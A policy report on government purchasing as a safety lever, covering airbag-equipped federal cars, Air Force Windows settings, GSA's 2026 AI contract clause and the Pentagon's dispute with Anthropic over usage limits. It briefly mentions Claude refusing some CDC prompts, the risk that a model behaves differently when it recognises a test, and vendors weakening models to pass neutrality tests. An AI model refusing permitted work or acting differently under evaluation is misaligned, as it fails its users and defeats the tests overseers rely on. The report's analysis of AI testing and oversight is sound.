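By 1968 GSA was having trouble buying cars. Walberg (1968), in *Government's Costly Requirements for Its Own Cars Hindering Sales*, reported that when it asked for bids on 3,177 sedans, only American Motors replied, where three or four firms usually did. Ribicoff hinted at an "unpublicized boycott" by the three biggest carmakers. Walberg, writing for a trade magazine, blamed the cost of safety rules. But the rules now applied to every new car, so they can't explain why carmakers preferred other customers. The price can explain it, because a ten-year-old legal limit kept the government from paying more than $1,500 for a sedan, while dealers paid more than $1,900 for similar cars. In the earlier formula, *B* had fallen to almost nothing, so a threat to buy elsewhere would have had no effect. According to GAO's *Federal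 Guidelines for Acquisition of Administrative Vehicles*, a price limit still confined agencies to the smallest American cars in 1980.

GSA also stopped requiring more than the law did. In 1970 the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, recommended that GSA "again undertake" advanced standards for government cars, so that the regulator could learn from those cars before raising the standard for everyone. GSA still has the power to set such standards, now under 40 USC 17102. It probably came closest to following the advice when it bought cars with airbags.

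### Five thousand Fords with airbags

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the regulator that grew out of the 1966 law, issued a rule in 1977 that would have required carmakers to fit either airbags or seat belts that fasten themselves. The agency cancelled the rule in October 1981, under President Reagan, and carmakers began to dismantle their programmes within hours.

Ford, however, was still paying for an idle pilot plant that could make airbags. By Albaum's account, Ford's head of safety engineering, Roger Maugh, suggested using it and worked out a plan with Raymond Peck, the NHTSA head who had cancelled the rule but thought airbags saved lives. GSA would ask for bids on 5,000 compact cars with driver airbags. The two agencies announced this in April 1983 without mentioning that Ford was waiting to supply the cars. Nader claims some of the credit, saying he persuaded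 the head of GSA in a 1982 meeting. He reports in *Government Could Become Nation's Shrewdest Consumer* that General Motors opposed the specification, and only Ford bid.

The sources disagree on how much of each car's price NHTSA paid. Albaum reports that it paid $7,000 a car, which appears to be the price of the whole vehicle. GAO's *Status of Two Department of Transportation Air Bag Projects* (1984) put NHTSA's cost at an estimated $1,050 a car on top of the normal price, or about $5 million in all. Transport secretary Dole's speech at the handover, *Delivery of Ford Airbag Cars* (1985), confirms that NHTSA paid only for the airbags. Either way, Ford did not have to absorb the cost of complying. The government was paying a willing supplier, and its buying power did not sway General Motors.

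In *Crash Experience of Government Sponsored Air Bag Vehicles Through March 31, 1989* (1989), Vernon Roberts of NHTSA (not the congressman) followed 6,800 federal Ford Tempos, including later orders, and 539 police cars with airbags added. The cars had covered about 315 million miles, and their airbags had inflated in 167 crashes. In those crashes, 14 drivers had moderate or serious injuries and none had worse. One driver died in another crash, when a Tempo hit a heavy truck at a closing speed of about 95 mph and the impact destroyed the electrical system before the airbag could inflate.

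GAO had warned in 1984 that the fleet was too small to show statistically how many injuries airbags prevented, and there was no matched group of cars without airbags. The data were more useful for checking whether airbags would go off at the wrong moment. Two did, both in parked, empty cars, and engineers changed both designs. But the Tempos had airbags only for the driver, so the data could not reveal the harm that passenger airbags later did to children and small adults.

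Nader argues that the order started competition over airbags. Four insurers bought Tempos of their own, and in 1988 Chrysler announced airbags as standard on six models, although its chairman had campaigned against them for years. But an early sales forecast doesn't fit this account well. At the end of 1985, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety expected Americans to buy at least 100,000 cars with driver airbags the next year. It expected 85,000 of these to be Mercedes, which had announced its American airbags in January 1983, before GSA asked for bids. Only about 17,500 would be Fords, on which the airbag was an $830 option that Maugh himself thought unattractive.

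Regulation is the stronger rival explanation. The Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that NHTSA had cancelled its standard without good reason, and in July 1984 the transport secretary, Elizabeth Dole, issued a new one. It required automatic protection in 10% of each maker's new cars from September 1986 and in all of them from September 1989, unless enough states passed seat belt laws first. A car with something better than an automatic belt for the driver counted as one and a half cars. Ford planned to comply mostly with motorized belts. It moved toward airbags in 1986, when it asked NHTSA to keep accepting cars with an airbag on the driver's side only. Ford told the Senate that it would make closer to a million such cars a year than half a million if NHTSA agreed.

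The rule therefore accounts for the volume of airbags. The purchase seems to have kept an American airbag programme going through the years when no rule was in force, and that may have influenced the rule as well. Diane Steed, who succeeded Peck at NHTSA, told Albaum that the belief in airbags among people at Ford mattered to the officials who wrote it. Albaum, a former insurance executive, sat on the board of the institute that campaigned for airbags and doesn't claim to be neutral. But he credits Peck's initiatives, including the GSA order, with bringing driver airbags to market before the rule took effect. Nobody can say how many months or years sooner they arrived because of the order.

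### The Air Force and Windows

In the early 2000s the US Air Force spent more on patching flaws in commercial software than on buying new products, as its chief information officer, John Gilligan, said in Route Fifty's *Services demand security in enterprise deals* (2005). Air Force commands bought separately and configured their computers in thousands of different ways. According to Lopez's *New agreement will strengthen network security*, technicians in most places installed each patch one computer at a time, which usually took months.

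In November 2004 the Air Force merged its Microsoft purchases into one contract for software and one for support, covering about 525,000 computers. It also moved to three standard configurations with the security settings chosen in advance. In Route Fifty's *Microsoft pact with Air Force could be model for DOD* (2004), Gilligan called this "holding manufacturers accountable". Route Fifty and SC Media's *Air Force consolidates Microsoft contracts to improve security* both report that the software contract replaced 38 licence agreements, but Route Fifty counts seven earlier support contracts and SC Media counts nine.

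In 2004 Gilligan expected savings of about $100 million over six years, or $17 million a year, but Nextgov's *Lessons From A Software Revolution* (2010) reports $100 million every year, citing Gilligan's successor. Neither figure comes with a calculation, and the two may measure different things, since the earlier savings were to come from buying under a single licence and the later ones from less work on testing and administration.

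The security results are also uneven. Nextgov's *Air Force desktop initiative named top cybersecurity success story* (2007) reports that the time needed to patch the network fell from 57 days to less than 72 hours, which is plausible because the Air Force could now send one patch to every machine at once. Nextgov's *Security First* (2009) reports that the Air Force blocked 85% of attacks, but that figure means little without an earlier rate or a counting method. Most of the improvement seems to have come from the Air Force managing its own computers better, which it could have done without any concession from Microsoft.

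Microsoft agreed to test every security patch on the Air Force's configuration before releasing it. This testing matters because computers with the same configuration can all fail together. In *Be Careful What You Wish For, Air Force*, the security specialist Shostack pointed to a British contractor that had taken down at least 40,000 computers at a government department while trying to install a patch.

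The settings spread quickly inside government. Slides by Heitkamp (2007), the official who ran the programme, list the National Security Agency, other federal bodies, the armed services and Microsoft as joint developers. The Pentagon adopted the approach, and the civilian agencies then did the same under the name Federal Desktop Core Configuration. Route Fifty's *FDCC model branches out* (2008) reports that Dell, Hewlett-Packard and Emtec began delivering an Air Force order of 150,000 computers with the settings already in place in July 2008. NIST, the federal standards institute, published the settings and changed 40 of them in June 2008 after public comments and reports from agencies.

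For customers outside government, much less changed. Roger Grimes, a security architect at Microsoft, denied press reports of a special secure Windows. The blog Grand Stream Dreams (2009) quotes him as saying that the company had only helped to tighten the settings, as it would for any customer that hired it. A private firm could copy the published settings, much as Italian public bodies could learn from Consip's prices. But it had to choose to do so and accept the inconvenience. The Air Force's version, for example, took administrator rights away from ordinary users. Similarly, Oracle offered other customers the secure database configuration from its 2003 Energy Department contract as an option, according to eWeek's *Microsoft, Dell Snag Air Force Deal*.

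Consolidating purchases does not improve security by itself. In 2026 the Pentagon merged its Microsoft licences again, into a contract worth $9.69 billion. Its chief information officer gave the aims as "optimization and efficiency" in GovCIO Media's *Pentagon Targets 'License Sprawl' With $9.69B Microsoft Contract*, whereas Gilligan had put security ahead of savings.

### Which of these conditions AI systems meet

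Government purchasing has a record of spreading equipment and settings that are easy to check. An inspector can see whether a car has dual brakes, and a program can read whether a firewall is on. Some AI requirements are similar. A buyer can check whether the system keeps logs, whether a risky function is off by default, or how many days the vendor takes to fix a reported fault. The 5% cap on missed emergencies is much harder to check, because the result depends on definitions and on having enough cases. A triage model needs a standard of judgment, and the examples in this section don't show purchasing spreading one.

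**Each case had a willing supplier.** Carmakers already sold most of GSA's 17 devices, Ford had an idle plant, and Microsoft was working for a paying customer. When General Motors didn't want to supply airbags, it didn't bid. AI buyers can probably meet this condition if they ask for something that at least one vendor has already built and wants to sell. One vendor is enough to start with, as it was for GSA, and buyers should expect to pay.

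In principle, AI systems can produce data from use faster than airbags did. The airbag fleet needed more than four years to produce 167 deployments, while the Thessaloniki test of triage models had 39,375 hospital visits to draw on. But NHTSA sent its own investigators to crashes, and an airbag in a 1985 Tempo was still much the same device in 1989. A vendor may replace an AI model several times in that period, so records are of little use unless they show which version made each decision. Under an arrangement like the Air Force's with Microsoft, a hospital group could require the developer to run the group's own test cases on each new version before releasing it.

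A government's purchasing requirement can reach everyone if a regulator later makes it compulsory. NHTSA's predecessor could build on GSA's list of safety requirements for government cars, and NHTSA's 1984 rule led Ford to plan to make airbags by the million, when they had been an expensive option. No regulator made the government's Windows settings compulsory for private firms, and they stayed mostly inside government. An AI triage tool that counts as a medical device already has a regulator that could adopt a good hospital requirement, but no US agency has the power over general-purpose models that the 1966 law gave the government over cars. Customer demand can sometimes spread a safety feature without a rule. Albaum notes that this happened with airbags in Canada, Australia and much of Europe, because American experience had persuaded buyers there to want them. For that to happen with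 AI, the first buyer would have to publish its results, including the failures.

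## What has the US government's central civilian buyer required of AI vendors?

GSA, which drew up the list of car safety devices in 1965, now negotiates government-wide AI contracts that other agencies order from, such as those on the Federal Supply Schedule. When GSA adds a clause to those contracts, a vendor has to accept it or find another way to sell to federal agencies.

In 2026 GSA published three versions of a contract clause for AI, all numbered 552.239-7001. The first would have stopped vendors from enforcing many of their own safety limits. The version now in force drops that restriction and requires vendors to warn agencies when a model's guardrails get weaker, but it relies heavily on vendors making "reasonable" or "best" efforts.

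### Instructions from the White House

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies, has issued three memos that shape how agencies buy AI.

The April 2025 memo M-25-21 covers how agencies use AI. Its strictest rules apply to "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a main basis for decisions with serious effects on people's rights or safety. An agency must test such a system and assess its likely impact before using it, then monitor it, train the staff who run it, and give people a way to appeal. Triage software in a federal veterans' hospital would almost certainly qualify. The memo sets no pass mark, though, so the hospital would have to choose its own version of the 5% cap on missed emergencies.

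M-25-22, issued the same day, covers purchasing. It directs agencies to keep control of their data, avoid contracts they cannot leave, and prefer American AI. M-26-04, issued in December 2025, carries out President Trump's July executive order against "woke AI". It requires agencies to buy only language models that meet two "unbiased AI principles", truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The memo expires after two years.

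The memos bind agencies, so they affect vendors only through contracts. Each agency could have written its own terms, but GSA's clause is an attempt to write them once. Its definitions cite both 2025 purchasing rules and the neutrality order. The law firm Baker Botts points out that OMB has declared compliance "material to contract eligibility and payment". This could let the government sue a vendor that broke the terms for three times the government's losses under the False Claims Act.

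### Three versions of one clause

GSA released the first draft in March 2026 and extended the comment period after strong criticism from contractors. In June it published a second draft in *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), a notice in the government's official journal. GSA received more than 75 comments by the August deadline.

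GSA issued the final text at the end of September as a "class deviation", which changes its purchasing rules for a whole class of contracts before formal rulemaking. On October 19, the clause became compulsory for new GSA purchases within its scope. In *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275*, GSA's procurement chief, Koses (2026), let individual contracting officers decide whether to apply it to existing contracts.

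The table sets out the main terms. The March wording comes from the draft itself, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The June terms come from *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, by the lawyers Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026). The final terms come from the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, FedScoop reporter Will's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026), and technology consultant Zava's *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (2026).

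| Term | March draft | June draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Contracts for "Artificial Intelligence capabilities", including AI that the vendor uses to do the work | Contracts in which a language model processes government data, except in common products such as word processors | Purchases in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data, including document tools; not a vendor's internal use |
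| Permitted use | "any lawful Government purpose", with no refusals based on the vendor's "discretionary policies" | The purposes defined in the contract or order | The March wording does not return |
| Neutrality | "commercial efforts" to supply a "neutral, nonpartisan tool" | The vendor must "ensure" truthfulness and neutrality | "reasonable efforts" toward "accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity" |
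| Government tests | At any time, with the government's own benchmarks; the vendor must supply the tools | Same right; the government reveals its benchmarks only if it acts against a vendor over bias | Same right; the vendor makes "best efforts" to supply the tools |
| Weaker guardrails | Notice within seven days of identifying the change | The same, or as soon as practicable if the change was unplanned | Notice within seven days of identifying the change |
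| Incidents | Report within 72 hours, then daily updates | The same | Report a material violation of the clause within 72 hours |
| Flow-down | The main contractor answers for every AI provider | Separate terms for four kinds of supplier | Terms pass to subcontractors that handle government data |
| Liability | Cost of removing the system after a termination over neutrality | The same, up to a percentage that the contracting officer sets | Up to 25% of the affected order |

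### The vendor's own safety limits

Under the March draft, a system could not refuse to produce outputs or analyses because of the vendor's "discretionary policies". GSA added that this did not require anyone to retrain a model or change its weights, the numbers a model learns in training.

Developers limit what a model does partly by training it to decline certain requests, and partly with separate filters and terms of use. On a plain reading of that exception, a vendor could have kept a refusal learned in training but would have had to switch off a filter that did the same job. *Navigating the GSA's Proposed AI Procurement Clause*, by the law firm Ward & Berry, objected that developers cannot cleanly separate safety mechanisms from the rest of a model, and that GSA had not defined "discretionary". The draft's ban on refusals might have forced vendors to weaken their guardrails, and the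 draft also required them to report any such weakening.

GSA wanted the ban because an agency that has built its work around a model does not want the supplier ruling out a lawful task halfway through a contract. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* notes that the draft appeared just after the Pentagon had demanded the same freedom to use Anthropic's models for any lawful task.

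Contractors and civil-liberties groups both opposed the term, and it was gone by June. The government's licence then covered only the work in the contract and the features that the vendor sells commercially. Removing this government demand was the clearest safety gain between the drafts. But the vendor's limits stay as they are, good or bad, because the clause sets no minimum standard for what a guardrail should block.

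### Neutrality and truthfulness

The March draft named "Diversity, Equity, Inclusion" as an example of the ideological dogmas that a system must not favour. The June draft dropped the example but required vendors to "ensure" neutrality, rather than make commercial efforts toward it. Pullin and colleagues call this the one area where the June draft was stricter than the March draft.

Vendors and civil-liberties groups objected to the provision for different reasons. BSA, which represents software companies, wanted to limit the duty to commercially reasonable efforts and have the government use widely available tests instead of undisclosed ones. Four advocacy groups, led by the Electronic Privacy Information Center, wanted the whole provision removed. They argued that nobody had explained how to measure "objectivity" or "historical accuracy", so an administration could fail any model whose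 answers it disliked, and developers might try to pass by making their models less accurate or less safe (EPIC, 2026).

The final text is a compromise between the two sides. It mostly drops the term "unbiased AI principles" and calls for vendors to make reasonable efforts to ensure that a model answers factual questions accurately and indicates uncertainty. In *'Hallelujah': Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026), the procurement scholar Jessica Tillipman welcomed the changes, which she thought showed how unworkable the requirement had been, though the executive order behind it still stands.

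The effect on safety is mixed. Vendors have less reason to bend answers to suit officials, but the promise of accuracy is also weaker than it was in June. A triage model that misses 9% of emergencies has plainly broken a 5% cap, but its vendor may still have made reasonable efforts. To show that it hadn't, an agency would have to argue about how the vendor behaved instead of pointing to a number.

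### Warnings when a model changes

The duty to report weaker guardrails is the most direct safety requirement in the clause, and it appears in all three versions. A vendor has seven calendar days to report a material change that makes a model more biased or less truthful, or that loosens its guardrails or behavioural constraints. The report must describe the change, its purpose, how the vendor evaluated it, and any harm found.

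Zava notes that the seven days run from when the vendor identifies the problem, so the notice doesn't give advance warning. If a vendor updates a chatbot on March 1 and its engineers notice on March 20 that the new version more readily gives dangerous medical advice, the vendor can report this on March 27 and still comply. By then, the agency's staff will have used the less safe version for 26 days. A vendor that never tests its updates may have nothing to report. The clause would be stronger if it also required vendors to run a fixed set of safety tests on every update.

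When a vendor replaces a model, it must use reasonable efforts to offer the new model alongside the old one for at least 30 days if the new model is a major version, or 15 days if it is a minor one. The agency could use that period to run its own cases through both. Large developers may already do this voluntarily. Zava cites Anthropic, which gave 61 days' notice before retiring one of its Claude models on November 30 and named an available successor.

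The agency has less protection when a company other than the contractor controls the retirement of the underlying model. The contractor then only has to notify the agency within five business days of learning about the retirement and make best efforts to arrange access to the successor. Customers of small vendors that build on a large developer's model may therefore get the least time to respond.

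The March and June drafts separately required vendors to report incidents within 72 hours to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which defends federal networks. They took their definition of an incident from the law on federal information security, so it covers threats to data and systems, such as a break-in or a leak. A chatbot telling a veteran to ignore chest pain would not count. Unless such a failure resulted from a model change that the vendor had to report, the agency using the chatbot would have to find it through its own monitoring.

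### Who answers for the underlying model

A flow-down term is one the main contractor must pass on to its suppliers, including the developer of any model the contractor did not build.

The March draft made the main contractor responsible for every company that provided, operated or licensed the AI, whether or not it was a subcontractor. The June draft divided these companies into developers, operators, integrators and service providers, and gave each group its own duties. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026) observed in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* that the duties could still apply to firms that had no part in the main contract.

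*Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports objections from companies that deploy AI models and companies that publish them. Palantir, which runs other companies' models on its software platform, called it irrational to hold a platform responsible for a model it does not control, and urged GSA to withdraw the rule. Nvidia, which publishes models that anyone can download, argued that a publisher who never sees government data cannot commit to protecting it, so its open models would drop out of federal work. PSC (2026), a contractors' association, likewise called the duties unworkable for developers of open-weight models, whose learned parameters are public.

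GSA largely accepted Nvidia's argument that duties should depend on who handles the data. In the final text, the duties pass only to subcontractors that handle government data while designing, developing, deploying or running the AI. The main contractor is still responsible for meeting the clause and must make "best efforts" to vet those subcontractors.

Leaving publishers of downloadable models outside the clause seems sensible for data protection, since the clause still covers developers that host a model and receive the government's prompts. It also weakens control over changes in a model's behaviour less than it appears to. A publisher cannot alter the copy that a contractor has already installed, and the contractor decides when to update that copy and can be required to report the result. The agency does lose a contractual claim on the publisher for details of how it trained and tested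 the model. GSA could have kept some pressure on publishers by requiring contractors to use only open models with published safety tests.

### What a breach costs

The March draft set a special financial penalty only for violations of neutrality. If an agency ended a contract because the vendor's AI system broke the unbiased AI principles, the vendor would have to pay the reasonable cost of removing the system. A vendor that weakened its guardrails without disclosing it would face only ordinary contract remedies.

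Contractors won a limit on this cost. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reports that the June draft had the contracting officer set a cap, and required written notice and a chance to fix the problem before termination. The final text sets the cap at 25% of the affected order. On a $2 million order the cap is $500,000, which would matter to a small vendor but be trivial to a large one. On a discounted order it can be almost nothing. GSA negotiated a price of $1 per user for Claude in a deal running to October 31 (Will, 2026, *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month*), so an order for 10,000 users would cap the vendor's liability at $2,500.

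The final text strengthened one remedy by letting the government suspend a system "at any time". The earlier drafts allowed suspension until the vendor had dealt with the system's performance problems. An agency that distrusts an update can now stop using the model without first proving a fault, which is useful when the evidence takes weeks to collect.

### Can GSA test what it buys?

The government's right to run its own tests may be the most valuable term in the clause, because it doesn't depend on what the vendor chooses to disclose. The tests can cover bias, truthfulness, safety and "other factors determined by the Government". The government can test the system as the vendor has set it up for federal users, which matters because the same model can behave differently once a vendor has added instructions, filters and document search.

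GSA has two ways to test AI models. In August 2025 it opened USAi, a shared platform that gives federal staff access to models from several developers, so that agencies can compare them before buying. In March 2026 it made a testing agreement with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the group at NIST that evaluates advanced models. The center has specialists whom most agencies could not hire on their own, and a central buyer can use their work on behalf of every agency that uses the same product.

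The volume of testing need not be a problem. Suppose a model gives in to 2% of harmful requests, and an update raises this to 4%. Putting about 900 test requests to each version would give an 80% chance of detecting the rise, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. A computer can do that in an afternoon, whereas the hospital in the earlier example needed about 1,900 patients to check its triage tool. Writing requests that resemble what staff and the public ask is harder, because those requests differ between a tax office and a veterans' clinic. Results from USAi can't replace an agency's own tests, since the agency's product may give the same model different instructions.

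Neither GSA's three texts nor the accounts of them by lawyers, reporters and advocates mention a published test result, a suspended model or a contract ended under the clause. The clause has been in force for less than seven weeks, so the lack of reported enforcement means little. The lack of published test results is more concerning because the clause doesn't require any to be published. Under the March draft, the government's benchmarks and methods were government data that it had no duty to disclose.

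Keeping the test questions secret helps prevent vendors from training their models to pass them. But a vendor that fails a secret test can't tell whether the test was fair, and other buyers learn nothing from it. The June draft addressed the first problem by requiring the government to reveal its methods if it punished a vendor for bias. GSA could address the second by publishing scores and a few sample questions while keeping the rest secret.

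### How far the clause gets

Vendors will probably accept the final clause, because GSA made it much less burdensome. According to Baker Botts, the March version was a take-it-or-leave-it offer that gave vendors 60 days to agree or lose access to GSA's schedule. In a comment, an association of federal suppliers warned that heavy burdens would drive companies away and leave the government "less, not more, secure" (Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, 2026). These suppliers had an interest in lighter terms, but a developer earning under 3% of its revenue from the public sector could credibly threaten to leave, particularly while the ban on refusals put its safety policies at stake. In the earlier formula, GSA reduced *C* and *L* until even a modest *B* was enough.

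The clause's provisions for checking compliance are its most ambitious part and the least proven. Only the government's own tests check compliance without relying on the vendor's word. Otherwise, a contractor can demonstrate compliance by providing subcontractors' attestations and records of its own checks. Much of the documentation that the March draft required was material that vendors already published.

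The clause also requires few changes to products. The most likely is a better record of what AI agents do. A system that takes several steps to answer must provide a summary of those steps, including the documents it consulted and the model that handled each request, in a form that agencies can retrieve automatically. Zava reports that this requirement covers only functions the system already performs and records, though a vendor without a required capability can promise to develop it. According to the clause, the summary is "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning", but an investigator could still use it to find out which document led a chatbot to a wrong answer.

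Zava already advises private companies to copy GSA's 30-day comparison period and right to test the live system into their own contract renewals, while warning that they lack GSA's bargaining power. A company can copy the published wording for free, but it still has to persuade its vendor to agree and then write its own tests.

### Whose priorities the terms carry

The strongest reason to distrust a central clause is that it lets an administration put whatever it wants into every contract at once. For example, GSA's first draft would have barred vendors from refusing lawful requests and named diversity policies as a dogma, and neither provision was based on evidence about which AI systems harm people. A later administration could use the same clause to demand different opinions. If each agency wrote its own terms, a bad requirement in one agency's contracts would not automatically spread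 to the others.

Dispersed purchasing would have given limited protection here, though, because the neutrality rule came from an executive order and an OMB memo that bind agencies however they buy. Each agency would have had to write its own neutrality clause, and each clause would probably have received less scrutiny.

In GSA's defence, anyone could read the drafts and object, and objections led to changes. GSA dropped the ban on refusals after the first round of comments and most of the neutrality language after the second. The final clause also contains nearly the same test that Tillipman had proposed for deciding which traces of government activity need protection. Critics rarely get to influence terms that a single agency negotiates in private. However, most commenters were sellers, and they pushed for lighter duties as well as fewer political ones.

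Public comment also affects only the written terms. The final text still lets the government test for "unsolicited ideological content", a phrase whose meaning will depend on benchmarks the public may never see. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation told FedScoop that she did not know exactly what it meant. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, which had joined the objections to the drafts, thought the shorter clause left much less opportunity for political misuse, though an official could still use it to pressure a vendor.

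GSA has promised another round of comment when it turns the deviation into a formal rule, but has set no date. Until then, it can keep, change or withdraw the clause as policy. M-26-04 expires in December 2027, but the clause has no expiry date, so the ideological tests could outlast the memo that helped produce them.

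## What happened when the Pentagon and an AI vendor disagreed about safety limits?

GSA dropped its demand for "any lawful" use after contractors and civil-liberties groups objected, but the Defense Department kept making the same demand of Anthropic. Anthropic refused to lift two limits on the use of its Claude models, so the department stopped buying from the company and barred contractors from using Claude in their work for the department. A federal court ruled against the government in August 2026, and another ruled for it in September under a different law.

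The vendor wanted the safety limits and the buyer wanted them removed, so the dispute is a good test of what a powerful buyer can do, but not of whether buyer power makes AI safer.

### Who buys AI for the US military

The Army, Navy and Air Force each run their own purchasing organisations, which handle most of the military's equipment money. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, the department's central AI office, buys some AI for the whole department. Since August 2025 it has reported to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, who later negotiated with Anthropic.

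The unified commands, which direct forces from several services, mostly use what the services buy. Special Operations Command is the best-known exception. Congress gave it its own budget and the authority to buy equipment specific to special operations, and later gave Cyber Command similar powers. A command with these powers buys for its own users, so it should know better than a distant office what a model has to do, but it spends far less than a whole service. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command in September 2026, according to a report by The Intercept summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). If Hegseth gives it purchasing authority too, the same officers could specify autonomous weapons, buy them and use them.

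The military also gets AI through other companies. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described how this worked for Claude in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), relying largely on facts that neither side disputed. Defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, on the platforms of Anthropic's partners, and other contractors built Claude into their own products.

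On January 9, 2026, Hegseth centralized one contract term for all these buyers by ordering officials to put "any lawful use" into every department contract for AI services. Under that wording, Special Operations Command could still pick its vendor, but it could no longer accept a vendor's limit on a lawful use, even if its officers thought the limit was sensible.

### Who tests what the military buys

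The department and the cloud companies that host Claude test each new version before the department approves it. They give the model prompts that resemble real tasks and compare its answers with people's answers and with a baseline. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises the tests. This account comes from Anthropic's head of public-sector business, but the government also relied on it in court. By this account, the department and the cloud companies do much more checking than the hospitals in the earlier sections could manage.

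Weapons go through a separate process. Each service has an organisation that tests new equipment under realistic conditions. The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, which Congress created in 1983, approves the test plans for major programmes and reports the results to Congress. In May 2025 Hegseth cut that office from 94 staff to 46 and ended its contractor support. The services still run the tests, so the cut mainly weakened independent oversight of them. It probably made little difference to chatbots used for office work, because the office concentrates on major weapons programmes. It would matter more if the military built a language model into a weapon, which is one of the uses that Anthropic refused.

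Congress has since asked for more testing of AI. The defence authorization law for 2026, signed in December 2025, requires a department-wide policy on protecting AI systems from attacks, such as tampering with a model or hiding instructions in the text it reads. The department must also write security standards for AI developers into its contracts and set up a team to produce a common framework for assessing models. The framework is not due until mid-2027, about a year after the department agreed terms with eight companies for its classified networks.

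The department may also lack the people to do this work. According to Bot Mutiny, GAO found in October 2026 that the department had filled only three of its ten authorized responsible AI posts as of February. The council that coordinates the work did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025.

### From a $200 million contract to a blacklist

Anthropic's terms for military users were looser than its ordinary ones. By January 2026 they allowed offensive cyber operations, analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection. But they always barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system identifies a target, decides it meets the criteria for attack and fires without human involvement.

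In July 2025 the central AI office signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. That autumn the department wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its own AI platform, and told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" first. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Michael exchanged emails and draft wording from December until early March.

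Two incidents made the department more suspicious. Michael said that at a meeting on December 4, Anthropic's leaders told the department to call them in real time if it needed an exception. He later described this as a demand for "an approval role in the operational decision chain". Lin found no evidence that Anthropic wanted any control beyond the two limits. Then an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation abroad. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), press reports identified the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3. Amodei told the department that the company had no objection, but Michael wrote that the episode had raised doubts about whether the software would keep working.

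On February 24 Hegseth met Amodei. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said he had many other vendors who had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply it. The threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other treated it as essential.

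Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next afternoon, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave the Defense Department and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then ordered the label and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with Anthropic, including business unrelated to the military. Government lawyers later conceded that no law allowed him to give contractors that order.

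Civilian agencies complied within days, without first having to find a fault in Claude. GSA removed Anthropic's models from USAi, its testing platform, and the Treasury and the Department of Veterans Affairs cut off access.

The government was able to issue one order to every agency, but the agencies did not all want the same thing, and the ban was less complete than the announcements suggested. On March 4, the day Anthropic received the formal letter, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close here" on contract wording. In April, after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model strong at finding software flaws, news reports indicated that NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, had begun deploying it. As late as September, a top Pentagon official reaffirmed the blacklist despite comments by the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon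 official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*).

### Who should decide how the military uses a model?

The department's best argument is that the President and the officials he appoints decide how the country fights, within the limits that Congress and the courts set. A supplier that forbids a lawful mission takes over part of that decision, and voters can't remove the supplier. If eight vendors each had their own list of forbidden uses, an officer would have to know which model allowed which task, and the lists might change with every contract.

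The department also argued that commanders need to know that a system will work when they rely on it. Anthropic's restrictions had already stopped Claude from doing things that government users asked for. The case both sides discussed most involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian health agency that was using the commercial version of Claude in 2025. Claude refused some of the agency's prompts, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The case shows that vendors' limits can interfere with government work, though it did not involve the military version of Claude.

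Anthropic can't switch off a copy of Claude that the department has already installed. The copy does not change by itself, and the company cannot see what the department asks it. The two limits on the military's use of Claude were promises in a contract, and nothing in the software enforced them. The department first suggested that Anthropic could disable Claude in the middle of an operation, then shifted to the concern that the company could change the next version before delivering it. That concern is more plausible, because developers shape what a model refuses when they train it.

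Testing can reduce this risk but not remove it. To be 95% sure of seeing at least one refusal from a model that wrongly refuses one military task in a thousand, the department would need about 3,000 test prompts. A computer can run those in a few hours, and the old version can stay in service while they run. But the prompts have to resemble combat, which is harder to imitate than office work, and a model might behave differently if it recognises a test. A commander could therefore reasonably prefer a supplier that does not want to restrict him. However, mistakes by any vendor's model are hard to catch for the same reasons. The government conceded to Lin that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so its main remaining objection was that it did not trust the company.

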